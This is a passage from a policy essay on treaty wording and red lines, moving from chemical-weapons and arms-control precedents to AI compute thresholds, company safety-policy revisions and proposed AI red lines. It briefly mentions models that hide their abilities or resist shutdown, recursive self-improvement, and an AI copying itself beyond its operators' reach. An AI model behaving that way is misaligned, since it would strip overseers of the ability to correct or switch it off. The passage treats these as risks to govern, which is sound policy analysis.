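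In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid aerosol into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 people. Over 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Treating this as lawful policing would let a state develop and store incapacitating chemicals for its police that its army could also use, while treating it as unlawful would have left police with one option fewer in a siege where the militants had explosives. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted that using such chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia voted against, so it still disputes the reading most relevant to its own conduct.

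The war in Ukraine tests the clearest part of the rule, because driving soldiers out of a trench with gas is a method of warfare on almost any reading. The OPCW (2024), the convention's inspectorate, reported that two laboratories had separately found CS in a grenade from a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it. In February 2025 it reported CS in nine more samples, four from grenade shells, three from soil and two from vegetation, according to AFP's *Chemical weapons watchdog says found banned CS agent in Ukraine-supplied samples* (2025). A third report followed in June. By early 2026 Ukraine had documented more than 12,500 incidents involving Russian munitions with hazardous chemicals, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*.

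None of this proves who used the gas. The OPCW did not blame either side, and Ukraine denies using such grenades. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that Russia says it no longer has a military chemical arsenal. That could be true even if Russia had large stocks of CS, because the convention lets states keep it for their police. To establish a breach, an inspector who finds a crate of CS grenades still has to show that someone fired one in battle, and who it was.

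The United States and Britain also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. This accusation is easier to argue in law because the convention lists chloropicrin by name. A listed chemical can't count as a riot control agent, so nobody has to interpret "method of warfare". But the OPCW's visits confirmed riot control agents, primarily CS, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*.

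Ukraine's requests for technical help also did not automatically trigger a formal investigation of alleged use, which requires a "specific substantiated request" from a member. Arms Control Today described it as uncertain whether the first visit would provide enough evidence for one. In July 2025, Ukraine asked the OPCW's director-general to set up a mechanism that could identify the perpetrators and their sponsors (Ukraine 2025). The meaning of the rule is therefore a minor obstacle in this case compared with attribution, which is harder because police stocks are permitted.

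### Does vague wording change what states do?

The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in 1993 that ambiguous language, limited capacity and the time that changes take are among the main reasons states fail to comply with treaties. They thought that most governments generally try to keep their commitments, and that many apparent violations arise because the text allows several readings. This explanation fits the American policy on tear gas better than it fits Syria's chlorine attacks.

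Comparing vague terms with precise ones has the same selection problem as comparing bans with numerical limits, because negotiators tend to save vague language for the promises that governments least want to keep.

Linos and Pegram found an agreement whose difficult parts negotiators had little chance to soften. In 1991 about fifty people, most of whom did not represent governments, met in Paris for three days to discuss national human rights institutions, independent agencies that investigate abuses and advise on laws. A working group of four wrote principles behind the scenes, and the full meeting adopted them on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed them two years later, and some diplomats may not have realised what they were endorsing.

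The principles use firm language for some safeguards ("shall") and flexible language for others ("may"), and omit some that experts consider important. Linos and Pegram recorded whether the institutions in 107 countries had each of 22 safeguards. Those given firm and flexible language had been about equally common before the meeting, at 63 and 64 per cent, and experts later rated them equally hard to adopt. Among institutions founded after the meeting, a safeguard in firm language had a 74 per cent chance of adoption, compared with 55 per cent for one that the principles omitted, and flexible language did no better than omission.

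The table compares institutions founded before and after the Paris meeting.

| Countries | Wording of the safeguard | Chance of adoption before | Chance of adoption after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | Firm | 65% | 76% |
| Democracies | Flexible | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states | Firm | 65% | 81% |
| Authoritarian states | Flexible | 64% | 44% |

The fall from 64 to 44 per cent is the most worrying result for negotiators who see vague wording as a second-best option. Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments wanted credit for following the principles but feared a strong watchdog, so they adopted the firm safeguards and fewer of the others. Linos and Pegram expect a similar pattern in arms control, where a state with hostile neighbours might carry out the firm provisions and disarm less in other ways.

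The before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the rest, because it involves different countries. The study also measured which safeguards governments wrote into their laws, not how they behaved. Its flexible category combined vague terms with optional and conditional ones. Saying that a government "may" adopt a safeguard clearly leaves it free to refuse. Constructive ambiguity usually concerns the content of a real obligation, so the results probably exaggerate the harm it does.

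A vague obligation can lead to conflict when it has to be carried out, as a water dispute between Israel and Jordan shows. In their 1994 peace treaty, the two countries agreed to cooperate in finding Jordan another 50 million cubic metres of drinking water a year, but did not specify where it would come from or who would pay. Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, studied how they carried out the water agreement and found that when politics and water supplies were unstable, they came to see any clarification as part of a larger quarrel, and clarifying became much harder. Once a disagreement passed a certain point, it could turn into a conflict very quickly, though there were early warning signs.

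We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but the case helps explain why Israel's nuclear pledge was more durable. Jordan needed water, so a drought would force both governments to decide what the treaty meant. Washington and Jerusalem didn't have to agree on what "introduce" meant as long as Israel neither tested a weapon nor announced one. Vague wording is safest when the disputed situation may never arise, or when both sides would rather ignore it.

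### Repairing a vague text

Negotiators can combine a clear core with vague edges. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists particular chemicals, whose producers must declare their activities and may face inspection, and covers all other chemicals through a rule about their purpose. Arguments over tear gas therefore cast no doubt on the ban on sarin. This design fails when a state exploits the vague edges, as Syria did with chlorine, an unlisted chemical. The findings of Linos and Pegram suggest that a clear core might encourage this, because a government can point to its good record on the listed chemicals.

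A second repair is an agreed statement, which records the parties' shared interpretation alongside the treaty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to "significantly" increase the size of their missile silos, and defined the limit as 10 to 15 per cent of the existing dimensions. Even this definition needed explaining, because if both the depth and the diameter of a silo grew by 15 per cent, its volume would grow by 52 per cent (1.15³ − 1). The SALT II treaty of 1979 capped the increase in volume at 32 per cent.

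Agreed statements are hardest to get when they would be most useful. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the United States announced its own definition. The Soviet Union never accepted it and later deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced. Warnke's letter to Rabin had the same weakness. A majority vote, like the one on incapacitating chemicals, carries more weight than one government's announcement, but it may not persuade the state whose behaviour prompted it.

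The parties can also set up a consultative commission to settle questions as they arise. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles, but it didn't say exactly what that covered. American intelligence noticed a Soviet air-defence radar operating during missile tests, and the United States raised this privately in the treaty's commission in 1975. Soviet officials denied any violation, but the activity soon stopped, and in 1978 the commission agreed on a fuller definition. Privacy helped because the Soviet Union could change its behaviour without admitting anything.

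The commission had less success with a huge radar the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, but it exempted radars that track objects in space, and Moscow said this was one of them. The Americans discovered the site in 1983, and the two sides argued until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty. A commission can clear up an honest misunderstanding or give a government a quiet way to back down, but it can't make a government give up something it has decided to keep. It also works only if both sides attend. Russia called off a meeting of New START's commission in November 2022, while the dispute over converted American launchers was still open.

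## How well do numerical and graded limits on AI hold?

Lawmakers have mostly avoided vague key words in AI rules by using a number, the compute used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

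California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as mainly targeting well-resourced companies at the frontier of AI development.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third set of limits, in a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Its limits are much lower than the European and Californian ones. A developer who crossed the higher limits in the treaty would be in breach of it, whereas one who crosses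 the European or Californian line only takes on more duties.

| Rule | Figure (FLOP) | What happens above it | Why this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety and reporting duties | Aimed at frontier companies; matches a US order of 2023, since revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties concerning systemic risk | In 2023 it covered GPT-4 and very few other models |
| Draft treaty, new models | 10^24 | Prohibited | Slightly below strong models of mid-2025, to leave a buffer |
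| Draft treaty, further training of existing models | 10^23 | Prohibited | Many existing models are already public, but states can still prevent large modifications |
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve | Hobbyists would not reach it by accident, and models of this size have seemed harmless |

None of these figures marks a known change in what a model can do. They are all powers of ten, which helps them hold a little, since there are only six powers of ten from 10^22 to 10^27 and a government that proposed 1.3 × 10^25 would have to justify the figure. But the five limits in the table use five different powers of ten. In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed American limit of 10^25, saying it was about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI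 Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

### Why a fixed figure drifts

The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests meant much the same in 1990 as in 1974, because a kiloton does the same damage in any year. By contrast, the same number of FLOPs produces more capability every year, as researchers find better algorithms and data. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

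The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. If algorithms improved threefold each year, then after three years a developer could use 3³ = 27 times less compute, or 3.7 × 10^22 operations, to match a model that originally took 10^24 operations to train. The same 16 chips could do this in 27 days.

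The table shows how long it would take before a model could be trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the original compute. After the second period, a model that originally required compute at the treaty's prohibition line could be trained with no more than the amount at the treaty's monitoring line.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time until a tenth is enough | Time until a hundredth is enough |
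|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 times | 6.7 months | 13.5 months |

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They therefore want the treaty to restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs. Restricting research is much more intrusive than capping compute, but without it the cap would become less and less effective even if everyone obeyed it.

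Meanwhile, companies are spending far more on training, so a fixed threshold also covers more models each year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that in July 2025 France and Germany were pressing the European Commission to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months.

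So critics can reasonably call the same figure too high or too low. After three years of threefold annual improvement, the Commission would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to cover the same capabilities as in late 2023. To keep the line just below the leading models, which now use around 10^27 FLOP, it would have to raise the figure to several times 10^26. The two corrected figures differ by a factor of about a thousand.

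Whether to lower or raise a limit depends on what it is for. If the danger is a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the limit should fall as that ability takes fewer resources to develop. If the main danger comes from abilities that nobody has yet had time to study or defend against, there is a case for raising it. A government that wants to protect its own companies can also use this second argument, and other governments may have trouble telling whether it is updating the limit or gradually weakening it.

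### Moving work out of the count

A developer can also stay below a numerical limit by gaining capability in ways the limit doesn't measure. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model that is already trained, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute each time the model runs.

Drafters have partly dealt with later training. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its compute total, and the preamble to the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning. The draft treaty caps each further training run on an older model at 10^23 FLOP, so eleven runs of 9 × 10^22 could add up to 9.9 × 10^23, almost ten times the cap. Inspectors have to approve every run above 10^22 and could refuse one, but like the defender in the slice model, they would have nothing to show which run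 was one too many. A cap on the cumulative total would work better.

Running a model for longer is harder to deal with, because the existing thresholds count only training. In an example from *Beyond Training*, a capability needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but might need only 10^24 if the model reasons at greater length or produces many answers and picks the best. The developer would then be well below the European threshold instead of at the Californian one.

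In exchange for the saving in training, every answer now takes more compute. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 10^15 FLOP and the longer method takes 10^17. The developer saves about 10^26 FLOP in training and uses about 10^17 more on each answer, so it uses less compute overall until it has produced roughly a billion answers. A popular chatbot would soon pass that number, but a government or criminal group that wanted only a few thousand very good answers never would. The method is therefore most attractive to some of the users whom regulators have most reason to worry about.

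*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of a model's performance include the compute used to run it. This would make the measure more complete, but a developer can't know before release how long customers will have the model reason. A regulator would have to choose a standard amount, which users could exceed.

The third way is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can keep much of the larger one's performance. If the larger model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller one took 10^24, only the larger one would cross the European and Californian lines. Regulators would know about the larger model, but they might not know who had copied it.

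There is little sign so far that developers trim their training runs to stay just under a threshold. Scher and colleagues list estimates for three prominent models of 2025: 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. All three are at or below half the EU's threshold, and limited chips or money would explain that as well as deliberate trimming would. Tens of models were about to cross the threshold in 2026, which suggests that many developers don't try hard to avoid it.

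This evidence is weak in both directions. Developers publish too little for outsiders to estimate the compute of many models with confidence, so outsiders may be unable to tell a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP from one trained with 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission could not impose fines under these rules until August 2026, so developers had little reason to stay below the line before then. The draft treaty would give them a much stronger reason, because it would prohibit runs above its limit.

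### What companies did to their own thresholds

AI companies have written policies that draw a different kind of line, based on what a model can do. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A typical threshold requires stronger safeguards once a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. These lines are graded, because more dangerous capabilities require stricter safeguards. Each company writes its own thresholds, judges whether its models have reached them, and can change the wording.

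Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all changed their policies in 2025 and 2026. The companies might dispute the last column's judgements about these changes.

| Date | Company | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold in two | Mostly a correction |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and moved persuasion out of the framework | Partly a simplification, partly a loosening |
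| April 2025 | OpenAI | Said it might release a "critical" model if a rival had released a similar one | Loosening |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover | Loosening |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Sharpened its definitions and added a threshold for harmful manipulation | Correction and tightening |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrote its policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports | Looser triggers, more disclosure |
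| April 2026 | Anthropic | Clarified its threshold for speeding up AI research | Correction, towards the more permissive reading |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added an earlier warning level and a higher security standard for misuse | Tightening |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Correction, by its own account |

Anthropic (2026) logged its change of May 2025 as a minor revision to a footnote. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the revision excluded other sophisticated insiders too. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It had narrowed the requirement just before it had to meet it, though it may have been right that no developer could yet stop such people.

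The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* went further. The previous version had allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough from a threshold or the required safeguards were in place. The new version relied more on public plans and on reports estimating the risk from all of Anthropic's models. In April the company added that it remained free to pause development even where the policy did not require it. GovAI, a research organisation, thought on balance that honesty about constraints was better than commitments the company would not follow in practice. That defence is fair, but it implies that Anthropic would not have kept its old commitments.

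The clarification in April 2026 concerned a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling the overall rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic said it meant the overall rate. The difference could be large. Suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from increased compute. Doubling researchers' productivity would then speed up progress by only 50 per cent, and their productivity would have to triple for progress to double. Anthropic said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, and it may have intended this meaning all along. But a reader who had assumed the other meaning would have expected the threshold to apply much sooner.

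OpenAI's changes of April 2025 were less serious than summaries suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously refused to release any model that posed more than a medium risk, and would now consider releasing high-risk ones with suitable safeguards. But the old rule had applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was partly one of labels. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI also began studying further dangers, such as models that hide their abilities or resist being shut down. The exception for rivals is harder to defend, because it lets the least cautious company move the line for everyone else.

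A capability threshold had a visible effect in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also started rewriting its Preparedness Framework, because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. A critic had warned in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out how to respond at the critical level, and it was still deciding when it made the Astra announcement.

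Google DeepMind's record is the most reassuring of the three. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a new security standard that adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups, and a new warning level that applies before a model reaches a critical one. The company also added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. If these thresholds were salient, companies would probably converge on them, but on persuasion and manipulation these two moved in opposite directions.

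Companies made several of the changes when a model was near the relevant threshold. This timing is consistent with companies wearing down inconvenient limits, but also with companies learning, because a company finds out most about a threshold when it first has to apply it. The wording of a change seldom shows which was happening. It would help to know whether the company would have made the same change with no model close to the threshold, but outsiders can rarely find that out.

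### The specification problem

Two weeks before its rewrite, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A more precise test would have been easier to apply, but it might have measured something other than the ability to automate AI research.

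Researchers described this difficulty in interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025, with 25 of the 182 people invited. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

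The interviewers asked whether any red lines should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Participants were divided, and even supporters saw problems. The main one was the specification problem. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. "No autonomous self-improvement" is close to what people fear, but there is no agreed test for it. A score on a particular benchmark is easy to check, but it could flag harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

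Others worried about timing. One participant from a leading company thought that any threshold set early would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because models might pass it without much happening. Another warned that a line could block useful work if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is close to Schelling's view that simple bans are crude but easy to recognise.

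Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. Required reports would inform governments without committing them to a numerical threshold. But governments would have to decide afresh how to respond to each report, which is the situation that salami tactics exploit.

The sample was small and not random, and people who already had strong opinions may have been more willing to talk. The sample is therefore better evidence about the arguments than about how many researchers hold each view. But the specification problem doesn't depend on the sample. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) independently describes a similar trade-off between accuracy and verifiability when choosing the conditions for relaxing a treaty.

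### The case for numbers

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. A developer can estimate compute in advance, so a government can stop a training run before it produces a dangerous model. With a capability threshold, someone has to build the model before testing it.

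Compute is also easier to count than most things that matter about AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends it as an objective proxy that allows early intervention. Chips can perform more operations per second with less precise numbers, so a developer might try to count each low-precision operation as only a fraction of one. To prevent this, the draft treaty would count either the raw total or its equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

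Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over qualitative wording, and cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. The precedent supports them only partly, because there was a long dispute over Soviet yields. Inspectors inside a data centre would have much better evidence than a seismologist thousands of kilometres from a test site, but they could inspect only the data centres they knew about.

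A crude numerical threshold can work better than a vaguer rule if crossings are easier to prove. To take invented figures, suppose a capability threshold covered 90 per cent of dangerous models, but inspectors could prove only half of the crossings. They could then act against 45 per cent of dangerous models. If a compute threshold covered 70 per cent but inspectors could prove 95 per cent of the crossings, they could act against about 67 per cent. If better algorithms later cut the compute threshold's coverage to 40 per cent, that figure would fall to 38 per cent, and the capability threshold would work better unless the compute threshold was updated.

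Setting a ceiling low delays the point at which better algorithms make it unsafe. Scher and colleagues set theirs below the level at which they expect danger, partly for this reason. If danger began at 10^25 FLOP, a cap of 10^24 would leave a tenfold margin, which would last about two years at threefold annual algorithmic improvement and under seven months at sixtyfold. They admit that nobody knows where the danger begins. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on the best methods for estimating these risks.

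### Is planned revision different from erosion?

All these rules were written with the expectation that their numbers would change. Yearly changes may seem to sacrifice the stability that Schelling wanted, though they are less damaging if the parties agreed beforehand who could make them and on what grounds. Other governments would then have less reason to read a change as a sign that no limit will hold.

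Existing rules give the power to revise thresholds to different people. The European Commission can change the EU's figure through a delegated act, which does not require a full new law. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but an amendment replaced this with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly. Those recommendations change the law only if the legislature acts on them. Companies can change their own thresholds whenever they like, so their revisions are the hardest to distinguish from erosion.

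A power to revise may also go unused. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the European Commission had made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

Finke considered how governments might plan to loosen a cap on training compute. He recommended a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for continuing development safely. This separates the decision to relax the cap from the moment when someone wants to exceed it. But he expected companies to try hard to meet whatever condition the organisation chose, whether or not they had reduced the risk.

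The draft treaty has a more serious weakness in the opposite direction. The head of its technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could block approval. In most arms control agreements, a veto over amendments protects the existing limit, but this limit weakens each year as algorithms improve. A government that wanted a looser cap could therefore get one by blocking reductions.

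Drafters could reverse this by writing automatic revisions into the treaty. The cap could, for example, fall to a third of its previous level each year unless both governments agreed to stop the reductions. Neither government could then weaken the limit by doing nothing. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the treaty would forbid more and more harmless training, which would give the two governments a good reason to meet and change the schedule.

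## Could any AI limit become as salient as "no nuclear explosion"?

A cap on training compute needs regular revision as algorithms improve. A ban on a kind of act would not have this problem, so campaigners and some governments have been looking for an AI equivalent of "no nuclear explosion". The record of other limits suggests six criteria for judging a candidate:

1. People without technical training can tell what it forbids.
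2. The activity changes sharply at the line, so there is no equally good place for a line nearby.
3. Other governments can see when someone crosses it.
4. Going slightly over the line has little practical use.
5. Nobody crosses it routinely already.
6. A shared event or tradition leads people to expect it to hold.

Even "no nuclear explosion" does not fully meet all six criteria. A chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, and Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear explosion does. But the monitoring network can miss small tests, which weapons laboratories would have found useful, and the recognised nuclear powers had set off about 2,000 nuclear explosions before they signed the ban. So a limit can hold even if it meets one or two criteria poorly, and it can take hold after states have crossed it many times, if they then stop.

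### No superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to ban it now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

Most people can picture a machine that is cleverer than any person, but they would find it harder to say when one had arrived, because "virtually all" intellectual work has no natural cutoff. Suppose evaluators listed 1,000 kinds of intellectual work and counted those at which a model beat the best people. A ban at 950 would be no more natural than one at 900 or 980. "All 1,000" would be salient, but a model could be dangerous long before that, since one that beat everyone at hacking, persuasion and AI research might score only 400.

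Most of the other criteria count against this candidate too. A company could train such a model and use it privately, so other governments might not find out. A model just short of superintelligence would be extremely valuable, and one just past it would be even more valuable.

Nobody has crossed the superintelligence limit yet, which counts in its favour, but the word is losing its meaning. President Trump used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general when he spoke at the UN in September 2026, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A ban on superintelligence makes little sense if the word covers every chatbot. Dulles set out to abolish the distinction between nuclear and other weapons, but the distinction between superintelligence and other AI could disappear without anyone intending it.

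The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN in September 2025, does not include superintelligence among its examples of possible limits. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of its lead organisers, said campaigners also want to limit the systems that would come before superintelligence, and "this is why we have a red line on self-improvement".

### No recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with people contributing less and less. This change is gradual, and the leading companies are already some way into it. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from under 5 per cent before Anthropic previewed its coding tool. Code output per person has risen eightfold.

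Suppose both figures describe the same code. For every 100 lines the staff used to produce, they wrote about 95 themselves. The same staff now produce 800 lines and write 160 of them themselves. Their share has fallen from 95 to 20 per cent, but the number of lines they write has risen by about two-thirds. Anthropic would therefore have crossed a limit on AI's share of the coding long ago, but would not be near a limit based on people withdrawing from the work.

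In the interviews by Field and colleagues, participants typically expected AI to speed up researchers first, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles. One researcher at a leading company complained that people imagine self-improvement will suddenly start working one day, when it seemed "much more gradual". In *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology also expects self-improvement to come through many compounding gains, and reports no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

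Among possible limits on using AI in AI research, only the two extremes are salient. "No AI in AI research" would forbid what every leading company does daily. "No AI research without people" would take effect very late, and a company could satisfy it by employing one person.

Another approach is to forbid self-improvement that nobody has authorised. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing in 2024, proposes that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Approval is either given or not, so an inspector could check for a signature, but a manager could approve a year of automated research with just one. Requiring human assistance as well would be stricter, but somebody would have to decide how much is enough.

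Outsiders might not see a crossing either. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and a fifth expected a public release. Companies also have a very strong incentive to cross, because each improvement helps them make the next. In June 2026 Anthropic warned of massive risks to society from self-improvement and urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026). A company can believe this and still carry on, because stopping alone would let its rivals pull ahead.

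Salience also depends on who is choosing, and the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI rapidly builds a better one, may be less familiar in China than in California. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people in China mostly don't think one is possible any time soon. This is thin evidence, and some prominent Chinese scientists supported the Beijing statement. But a limit can't serve as a focal point if one side doubts that the thing it forbids will happen.

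### No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment two years earlier. This limit is easy to understand, and most of its force comes from the tradition of not using nuclear weapons at all.

Few governments would want a machine to start a nuclear war. They might be more tempted by automatic retaliation if they feared a first strike would kill everyone with the authority to respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that purpose, though it reportedly left the final step to officers in a bunker.

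The line is sharp if it concerns only who gives the order, but much less sharp if it concerns who really decides, because AI could detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm, partly because the system showed only five missiles and ground radar had not confirmed them. If the same AI had processed the satellite and radar data, Petrov would have had less reason to doubt its warning, even though he would still have been formally in control.

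Nobody outside a government can check whether it is keeping this promise, since launch procedures are among its best-kept secrets. Other countries would probably learn of a breach only after it launched missiles, and perhaps not even then, because a missile launched by a computer looks the same as one launched by a person.

The 2024 statement created no treaty or inspections, and Russia was not a party to it. According to the *Global Call*, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed "guardrails" on AI at their 2026 summit, which is much looser wording. China has gone further in public. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that humans must always keep the final decision in military uses of AI, Xinhua reported. The dialogue on nuclear risks announced in Shenzhen would be an obvious place to turn the 2024 statement into something more durable. Neither country would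 have to give up much, so an agreement would be easier to reach but less impressive.

### No weapons that choose human targets

The UN and the Red Cross define autonomous weapons as ones that "select targets and apply force without human intervention", according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. This definition would cover the guns that warships have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and arguably landmines. A limit on machines that choose which people to kill is narrower and easier to defend. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office stated the principle that "some decisions must forever remain with the human being", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

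The difficulty is saying who chose the target. A soldier might pick out one man on a screen and send a drone after him, or might tell the drone to find and attack anyone carrying a weapon in a certain wood. The soldier makes a decision in both cases, but chooses a specific person only in the first.

The same drone can often fly with or without an operator, so its wreckage may not show whether it had one. UN investigators reported in 2021 that fighters in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a data link to an operator. They did not establish that any of the drones had killed someone this way, and the manufacturer has said that a person always decides whether to attack.

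Autonomy is also very useful in war, particularly against jamming. Suppose the enemy's jammers cut the radio link on 60 per cent of flights. A drone that needs its operator until the last second can hit its target on at most 40 per cent of flights, while one that can finish the attack alone does not have this limit. An army that gave up this advantage would want to be sure that its enemy had given it up too.

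The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the head of the Red Cross had asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. In August 2026 the two organisations were asking for negotiations to begin that November, at a review conference held every five years in Geneva. Fortune (2026) reported that they called the conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules and warned that a race towards more autonomy was already under way. The conference could at best start negotiations, so governments had missed the original deadline before they met. It also works by consensus, so any one military power can block a treaty.

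### No AI that copies itself beyond its operators' reach

A limit on unauthorised self-replication would forbid a model from putting a working copy of itself somewhere its operators cannot switch it off. Anyone who has dealt with a computer virus will understand the idea. Unauthorised self-replication is also the first example the World Economic Forum (2025) gives of behaviour that AI systems must avoid.

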